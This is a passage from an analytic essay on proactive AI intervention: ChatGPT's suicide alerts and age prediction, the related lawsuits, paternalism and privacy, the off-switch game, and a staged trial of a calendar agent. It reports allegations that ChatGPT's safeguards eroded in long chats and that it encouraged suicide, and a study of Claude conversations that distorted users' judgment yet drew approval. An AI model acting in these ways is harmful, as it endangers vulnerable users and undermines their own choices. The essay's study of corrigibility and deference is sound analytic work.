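The rules that apply depend on whether ChatGPT treats the user as an adult, which since January 2026 it has also partly inferred. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the evidence used, including the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teen settings, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

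If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, it applies stricter content rules, which the adult can remove by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Until then, the adult may also be unable to use Trusted Contact, which is only for adults.

Even if the system correctly guesses that a user is 15 and applies the teen safeguards, nobody receives an alert unless a parent has linked an account. If ChatGPT mistakenly decides that a linked teen is 18 or older, it ends the link and the family's safety notifications stop. OpenAI tells both the parent and the account holder when this happens, so they have a chance to correct it.

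### Lawsuits over too little intervention

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to ITC.ua, they allege that ChatGPT recognized his suicide attempts but neither ended the conversation nor started any emergency procedure. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the software detected the danger at least some of the time, but even its highest scores did not lead to a person being brought in.

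OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

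Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. In one, the family of Joshua Enneking, aged 26, alleges that he asked ChatGPT what would cause it to report a user to the police. It answered that reports were rare and usually involved imminent, specific plans. The family says he later described such a plan and nobody came. Whatever the court decides, describing a safety system loosely can be dangerous, because someone may rely on a rescue that the company never set up.

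By February 2026, a court had combined several of these cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised to handle the cases with care and asked people to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court.

The plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide as well as failing to prevent it. The difference affects what OpenAI owed these users. Someone who has made the danger worse has a much stronger duty to tell others than a stranger who overhears a worrying remark, who may have no duty at all.

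### How many alerts would be right?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used these data in September 2026. If the share hadn't changed, about 1.35 million of the 900 million users OpenAI reported in February 2026 would have had such conversations each week.

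Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, figures chosen only for illustration. Among a million users, 1,500 show signs of being in danger, and the detector finds 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are therefore correct. The other people flagged might be novelists, nurses or people grieving for a friend.

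Human review can considerably increase the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 1,215 of the 1,714 resulting alerts (71%) are correct. Together, the software and reviewers miss 285 of the 1,500 people. The reviewers read the same words as the software, so an ambiguous conversation may mislead both.

If all 800 million users had enrolled, the detector would raise about nine million flags a week. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would require roughly 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either it reviews far fewer users or its software acts only on much stronger evidence. Requiring stronger evidence would cause the software to miss more users in danger.

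A test in October 2026 suggests that missed alerts are a real problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on these accounts and received no parental alerts. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

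One conversation can contain dozens of prompts and should produce at most one alert, so getting two alerts from 450 prompts doesn't mean the system missed 448 emergencies. OpenAI says alerts can take a few hours to become active after a parent and teen link accounts, which might explain some of the missing alerts on newly linked accounts. But a parent who links accounts because they are frightened for their teen that night would face the same delay.

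In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alarm parents without cause, but judged this better than staying silent. By LookOut's formula, if 12% of alerts are correct, alerting is better than silence only when a correct alert does at least 7.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. When reviewers raise the share to 71%, the required ratio falls to about 0.4. Most parents would accept several unnecessary, awkward conversations to prevent a death, but most correct alerts would not prevent one.

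### Talking about suicide and attempting it

An alert can be correct about what someone said but still be a poor guide to what they will do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might die by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million who showed signs of planning, a detector that identified such talk perfectly would flag 800 people for each person who died, and the detector in the example would flag about 6,700. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so either detector would flag fewer people per attempt.

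*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies covering 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behavior only slightly better than chance. Newer statistical models use many factors at once and are better at ranking people by risk. But for most of the models reviewed in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019), at most about 1% of the people classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide.

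Asking people directly also misses many of those in danger. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of whether suicidal thoughts predict suicide. Only about 41% of the people who died by suicide had reported such thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them. Among all those who reported suicidal thoughts, 1.7% later died by suicide.

A chatbot might predict short-term danger better than these studies did, because it can learn what someone is thinking at two in the morning instead of at a yearly appointment. It can also connect remarks made weeks apart. OpenAI now gives its models short summaries of earlier safety concerns, and reports a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. That figure measures how well ChatGPT replies, not how well it predicts suicide attempts.

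To test predictions, researchers would have to know what happened to users afterwards. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Researchers would also need conversations from similar users who survived, to tell which signs were distinctive. They would have to account for the effects of the alerts too, because if an alerted friend visits and prevents an attempt, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm.

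Poor prediction of suicide is a strong argument against sending the police to everyone who mentions it, but a weaker one against asking a friend to call. Someone who would never attempt suicide may still be desperate and need company, so a friend's call can help even when nobody's life is at risk.

### An earlier app that nobody being watched had agreed to

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app for Twitter. It scanned the tweets of everyone its user followed, looking for phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", and emailed the user when it found one. The people who wrote the tweets hadn't signed up for this, and the app didn't tell them about the emails.

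Critics objected that an abuser could sign up for the app as easily as a friend could, and learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public, but people who post a sad remark among hundreds of others don't expect software to flag it to someone as a sign of suicide risk. The charity suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015.

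Trusted Contact lets users choose who receives an alert about them, but it can't detect whether a once-trusted partner has become controlling. Parental alerts are riskier in this respect because some teenagers are in distress about the parent who would receive the alert.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Philosophers often explain its two forms with an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a bystander may pull the man back if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

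*Soft paternalism* allows others to interfere when a person's choice is impaired or uninformed, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Once the person understands the danger and is thinking clearly, a soft paternalist lets them go ahead. *Hard paternalism* allows others to stop them even then.

Soft paternalism provides a good case for many alerts. A suicidal crisis can distort someone's judgment and then pass, while death is permanent. People in crisis may also be wrong about what others feel. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A friend who comes over can challenge that belief without forcing the person to do anything. Sometimes only the chatbot could prompt such a visit. Rottenberg, who was 29, had not told her parents, best friend or therapist about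 her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

The argument is harder to apply to someone whose choice may be competent. Suppose a woman with terminal cancer calmly discusses assisted dying, which is legal where she lives, and doesn't want her son to know yet. Alerting him would be hard paternalism. But ChatGPT can't examine her, and her messages may resemble those of someone whose depression will lift. A system could avoid having to distinguish the two by treating every wish to die as proof of impaired judgment, but its alerts about competent users would then be hard paternalism mislabeled as soft.

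A user may also be competent to decide whom to tell about their danger even if they aren't competent to decide whether to go on living. Someone too depressed to judge whether life is worth living may still know that their father would react with rage. Alerting him anyway overrides the user's sound judgment about whom to tell.

### Privacy and the risk of silence

Many people confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. An alert ends that secrecy, even without a transcript, and the recipient can't forget it if it is wrong. A stranger at OpenAI may also have read the conversation before the alert is sent. Other staff or contractors may read conversations for different reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive ones, to improve OpenAI's models. For teens whose accounts are linked to a parent's, the setting that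 allows this use is on unless a parent turns it off.

Some users will stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to alert others. Reiley suggested in *The New York Times* in 2025 that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared being committed to a hospital. An alert might have brought Rottenberg help, but she might have told ChatGPT nothing if she had expected one.

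Experimental evidence from medicine suggests that a promise of confidentiality makes people moderately more willing to confide. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Among those who heard a promise, 72% said they would return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, and 62% to one who explained its limits. The students were imagining a visit, and may have trusted a doctor more or less than they would a chatbot.

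Even a moderate drop in the number of people who confide in a chatbot matters. If 90% of people in danger would trigger an alert by confiding, but 30% stop confiding because of the alerts, the system reaches only 63%. Those who stop also no longer get the hotline number or the suggestion to call a friend.

### Deciding before the crisis

Advance permission addresses much of the privacy objection. An adult who sets up a trusted contact while well chooses who will be alerted and knows what the message will contain. A later alert follows the person's own plan, even if they would rather be left alone that night. Psychiatric patients make similar arrangements when they write instructions for their care during a future episode.

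Some people at risk want chatbots to alert others. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR about focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Participants thought it would help to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

But Trusted Contact works only for people who know it exists. NPR's reporter, who already used ChatGPT, had never heard about it from the app, and a colleague who created a new account didn't see it mentioned either. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that ChatGPT may mention it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. By then they may find it harder to set up or may not want to. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher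 at Johns Hopkins University, would like OpenAI to offer it to all users before any emergency. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Lockman also expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be reluctant to sign up. These people may benefit most from an alert, since those who have already confided in a friend have less need for software to tell someone.

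It is less clear that a teenager consents freely. Both parent and teen must accept the link, but a parent may make it a condition of having a phone. The teen can remove the link at any time, though the parent is notified. This lets a teen in an unsafe home stop the alerts, but a teen in crisis can also stop them, and the notice is then the only warning the parent gets.

Adults face the same problem, because someone who removes their trusted contact during a crisis cancels the plan they made for it. OpenAI could let users choose a 48-hour delay before a removal takes effect, which is about as long as the most acute crises usually last. The delay would have to be optional, with an exception for a contact who has become dangerous. Users would also need to understand, when choosing the delay, that they might later want to change their minds.

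## What separates the cases, and how to set and test a threshold

A defibrillator has seconds to decide whether to shock, while OpenAI's reviewers may take up to an hour to review an alert about suicide. The table compares the nine cases, counting the benchmarks as one, on the time available for a decision and five other differences.

| Case | What the system infers | Time to ask | Can anyone undo a wrong action? | Who bears a false alarm | How soon the error shows | Who can override it |
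|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LookOut | A wish to schedule something | Plenty | Yes, by closing a window | User | Seconds | User |
| Coding and writing assistants | A wish for help | Plenty | Yes, until people build on it | User | Seconds if rejected, much later if accepted | User |
| Benchmarks | A recorded or simulated need | Depends on the test | Yes, by rerunning the test | Nobody | At scoring | Researchers |
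| Background agents | A chore or problem the owner missed | Usually hours or days | Drafts yes, sent messages no | Owner, sometimes others | At approval, or when someone complains | Owner |
| Phone prompts | Stress, or a good time to walk | The prompt is already an offer | Yes, by dismissing it | User | Half an hour for steps, perhaps never for stress | User |
| Heart devices | A dangerous rhythm, lost pulse or crash | None to about 35 seconds | Shocks no, calls partly | Patient for shocks, often dispatchers for calls | When a clinician reads the record or a dispatcher calls back | Clinician for implants, wearer for watches |
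| Insulin pumps | Glucose heading too low or too high | Minutes, but the user may be asleep | A cut yes, a dose no | User | Minutes to hours | User, less so with the iLet |
| Brain stimulators | A need for more or less current | Seconds to minutes | Mostly | Patient | Minutes for stiffness, perhaps never for mood | Patient and clinician |
| Chatbot alerts | Danger of suicide | Minutes to hours | No | User and the alarmed contact | Days, or never | User, before the alert |

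### Why some systems go further than others

A defibrillator acts without asking because there is no time to ask. An insulin pump has enough time between doses to ask, but it acts without asking because it would otherwise be asking day and night. A background agent that finds one forgotten invoice a month can ask about each one.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also matters. *Position*, a paper on proactive AI, borrows a model from research on organizations. In this model, a job has a core of fixed duties, where departing from the rules has serious consequences. Around that core is a zone where employees can take the initiative because they can correct their mistakes. Beyond that zone, they exceed their role. The model fits a background agent that reads and drafts freely but needs approval to send, and an insulin pump that reduces the dose more readily than it increases it.

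The rule that an AI should act unasked only when its action can be undone doesn't fit the defibrillator, because a shock is irreversible. Failing to shock can also lead to death, so a designer has to compare how permanent the harm from each error is. It is hard to decide when a chatbot should send an alert, partly because a false alarm and a missed emergency can both do permanent harm.

Quick feedback also makes deeper intervention safer, since a pump can correct itself at the next reading. But feedback helps only if acting doesn't hide the mistake, and *Position* warns that early action can hide it by changing the situation. For example, if an agent moves a meeting, nobody finds out whether its owner would have kept it.

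Finally, owners can accept the risk of false alarms for themselves but not for a dispatcher or a colleague. Regulators and commercial pressures also shaped the designs, so these differences don't fully explain them.

### When it pays to let the person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine that is unsure of a person's wishes does better by letting them decide. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has value U for a person. The robot doesn't know U, but its only goal is to do what is best for the person. It has three options:

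- *Act at once,* which yields U.
- *Switch itself off,* which yields 0.
- *Propose the action and wait.* The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Compared with the better of the other two options, it gains:

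Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The first quantity is the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the average harm it would do by acting at once. Both are above zero if U could be either positive or negative, so even a fairly confident robot should wait.

Suppose moving a meeting has a 70% chance of saving ten minutes and a 30% chance of wasting 20. Moving it without asking gains one minute on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). The value of asking depends on how well the owner answers:

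| How the owner answers | Average gain if asking is free | Average gain if asking costs two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Correctly 90% of the time | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Approves everything | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| At random | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Asking an owner who approves everything is no better than acting, and it is worse if the question takes time. The original game has no penalty for asking, so it makes asking look better than it often is.

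Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is best when:

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The left side is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's answers depend more closely on what is good for them. The right side is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random.

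An unconscious patient can't answer, so the game supports a defibrillator that acts without asking. A freelancer may know things about an invoice that aren't in the mailbox, so a background agent can learn a lot by asking. Severe depression may distort someone's answer about a brain stimulator, but the answer can still be useful.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't improve an agent just by making it more uncertain. Some uncertainty is still necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person's judgment is imperfect, a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

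The game also gives an action the same value whether the person approved it or the robot took it without asking. Oh and colleagues found that skipping an approval can reduce people's trust in an agent, so asking has more value than the game gives it for decisions that people want to make themselves.

### Why acceptance can mislead

The off-switch game relies on people's choices to reveal what is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how those choices can mislead. If a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

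Their model describes someone looking through posts or videos. The person's reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side carries on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective side wants to. The expected number of items, T, and the expected value to the reflective side, S, are:

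T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

S = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

For example, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Value on reflection (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |

A rise in session length from five items to six doesn't show whether a platform's users are better or worse off. If the platform maximizes session length by making content harder to stop, users gain nothing from visiting, and they stop coming if it makes stopping any harder.

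A calendar agent is less tempting than a stream of videos, but it can have the same problem. A manager might have a weekly talk with a trainee. Each time something else comes up, the agent offers to postpone the talk, and the busy manager accepts. The agent learns that the manager tends to accept these offers, so it makes more of them. Two months later, the manager is dismayed to find that the two have hardly spoken. An agent with *PRISM*'s rule could favor the same wrong offers, even if it predicted perfectly which ones the manager would accept.

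Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of a similar conflict in real use. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in a separate set of user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the researchers acknowledge that some users may want to defer to an AI.

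Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. That can be wrong too, since a manager planning calmly on Sunday may schedule more talks than any week has room for. A designer can at least ask people later whether they are glad they accepted. In the model, even a small amount of such data can help distinguish chips from salad.

### No agreed measure of success

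A walking app can count steps after each prompt to measure whether the prompt worked. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) points out that open-ended assistance has no comparable validated outcome, so researchers have no shared reward for training an agent's timing. The survey also finds that two groups of researchers have largely ignored each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group carefully measured the harm from interruptions but had no capable assistant to test. Since 2024, the other has built capable agents but considered only part of that harm.

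Tang and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and studies of proactive systems. Only two measured outcomes for people, both session by session, and none followed individuals over a longer period. The designer of a new agent therefore has to choose a measure of success and should do so before seeing any results.

### A threshold for rescheduling meetings

Users can already let Microsoft's Copilot assistant move a personal appointment or one-to-one meeting if they later accept or schedule something else at the same time (Foran, 2026, *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook*). According to Microsoft, Copilot picks the free slot closest to the original time, within hours the user has allowed. It stops managing a meeting it has moved five times, because such a meeting probably isn't a priority.

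Copilot's users decide in advance which meeting should give way. The invented agent below has to infer that. It starts with these values, in minutes of both people's time:

| | Owner wants the meeting moved | Owner wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Move it | +10 | −20 |
| Ask | +8 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under LookOut's formula, the agent should ask when the probability that the owner wants the meeting moved is between 0.20 and 0.90, and move it without asking when the probability is above 0.90. A wrong move wastes 8 minutes of the owner's time and 12 of the other person's. If the designer counted only the owner's time, the threshold for moving the meeting without asking would fall to 0.75.

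| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Need | The owner has accepted an event that overlaps a one-to-one meeting, and would rather move the meeting |
| Evidence | Both calendar entries, priorities the owner has stated, and past calendar changes, but no private messages |
| Depth | Do nothing below 0.20, propose a new time from 0.20 to 0.90, and move the meeting above 0.90 if the owner has given permission |
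| Exclusions | Never move job interviews, medical appointments, or meetings that start within 24 hours |
| False-alarm limit | At most 10% of moves wrong, and at most two unwanted proposals per owner per week |
| Override | Either person can restore the old time with one tap for 24 hours, or until the old time if that is sooner |
| Permission | Covers one named series of meetings for 90 days, and only the owner can renew it |
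| Stopping | Go back to proposals after two reversals in a row or three moves of the same meeting, and shut down after any move without permission |

The exclusions apply no matter how confident the agent is. Tang and colleagues likewise treat permission and severe risk as hard limits that a large expected benefit can't outweigh.

The override works only if the old slot is still free, so the agent has to reserve it in both calendars for as long as either person can undo the move. It should also tell the other person that an assistant moved the meeting. Copilot doesn't yet do this, and sends an ordinary update as if the owner had made the change. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* describes a useful model for standing permissions, in which users can see recent actions and change or delete an instruction at any time.

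To decide what to do, the agent sometimes needs to know how much time a wanted move would save, as well as how likely the owner is to want one. If the only free slot is at 7 a.m., a wanted move might save four minutes instead of ten. The agent should then ask only when the probability that the owner wants the move is above 0.50.

Waiting can also be better than asking. Tang and colleagues stress that a silent agent can still act later, with more evidence. Suppose that on Monday there is a 0.6 probability that Friday's meeting needs to be moved. Asking now is worth four minutes (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2). By Tuesday, new information will raise the probability to 0.95 or lower it to 0.05. The agent would move the meeting in the first case, which is worth 8.5 minutes, and do nothing in the second. The first case must have a 61% chance to be consistent with Monday's estimate, so waiting is worth about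 5.2 minutes. The agent should wait unless the delay would waste more than 1.2 minutes, for example because the other person's calendar is filling up.

A question has no value as information if the answer couldn't change what the agent does. If company policy requires the owner to attend the new event and that event can't be rescheduled, asking which event to keep only wastes time.

### Testing it in stages

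In the record-only stage, the agent spends six weeks logging what it would have done and shows nobody. LookOut's manual mode similarly let users check its guesses before relying on it. Researchers then compare the log with what owners did themselves. If owners moved only 70% of the meetings that the agent scored above 0.90, its probabilities are too high. This stage also reveals meetings the agent would have missed, because owners still move them by hand.

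Researchers should score an agent when it stays silent as well as when it proposes something. On *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch daily life on video, a model called JoyAI caught 20% of the moments that called for help, more than any other model. But it intervened so badly overall that its F1 score was 1.67%, and it got no case fully right.

Timing needs its own score. *FLUID* (2026) gives each intervention a window that opens at the first sign of need and closes when help stops being useful, and varies the score within it. For the calendar agent, the window would open when the owner accepts the overlapping event and close when it is too late for the other person to rearrange their day. Owners should help set these windows. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) similarly judges an agent's timing in group chats by what the participants preferred.

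Next, the researchers randomize whether the agent makes a proposal or stays silent at each eligible overlap, as in a micro-randomized trial. A week later, they ask the owner the same question in both cases: "Are you happy with how this overlap was settled?" They also record how long both people spent settling it.

Suppose owners are happy with 70% of the overlaps that come without a proposal, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80% with one. They need about 600 overlaps, half with proposals, for an 80% chance of finding the difference. Fifty owners with two overlaps a week would supply these in six weeks, though the researchers would need more overlaps if each owner's answers tended to be alike.

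Some proposals should be for overlaps scored below 0.20, because otherwise the researchers can't tell from the trial whether the threshold is too high. They should log the probability that each proposal would be randomly selected. They can then estimate how other thresholds would have performed, but only for actions the agent sometimes took.

How the agent delivers a proposal may also matter. In a test of *Jarvis* (2026), a speech assistant for group conversations, people found it less intrusive when it raised a virtual hand before speaking. But everyone tried that version second, so they may just have become used to the assistant. To test this, the calendar agent could choose at random between a quiet mark on the calendar and a notification.

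The next step is to let the agent move meetings for a few owners who have given permission, at most once a day each. If the moves are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets the 10% limit on errors takes 29 moves without an error, or 46 with one. An owner with four moves a month would take almost a year to reach 46, so the researchers have to combine results from several owners. They should also check each owner separately, because a good average can hide frequent errors for one owner.

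Even after release, the agent should stay silent at a random 10% of overlaps. Without these cases, it would gradually lose its evidence of what owners do when it doesn't step in.

### Checking what people can do without it

The trial should also test whether owners can still manage their calendars alone. After three months, the researchers could switch the agent off for two weeks for a random half of its users. A third group would never have the agent, only a button that finds a new time on request. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) cites a study in which people called on an assistant only a fifth as often as an always-active version stepped in, so the button group would probably do more of their scheduling themselves.

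The researchers could measure:

- how many overlaps people leave unsettled until the day of the meeting
- how long they take to settle one
- whether the meetings they keep match the priorities they wrote down before the trial
- how many deliberately bad proposals they reject while the agent is still on, having agreed to this check beforehand

In the first few days after the agent is switched off, people may miss overlaps just because they still expect it to catch them. The researchers should warn people beforehand and report those days separately.

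Some loss of skill may be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Similarly, a manager who becomes slower at comparing two calendars has lost little if the agent is reliable. The loss is more serious if the manager can no longer say why the talks with the trainee matter, or approves every proposal to postpone them. Then the agent should stop choosing which meeting to move and go back to pointing out the overlap.
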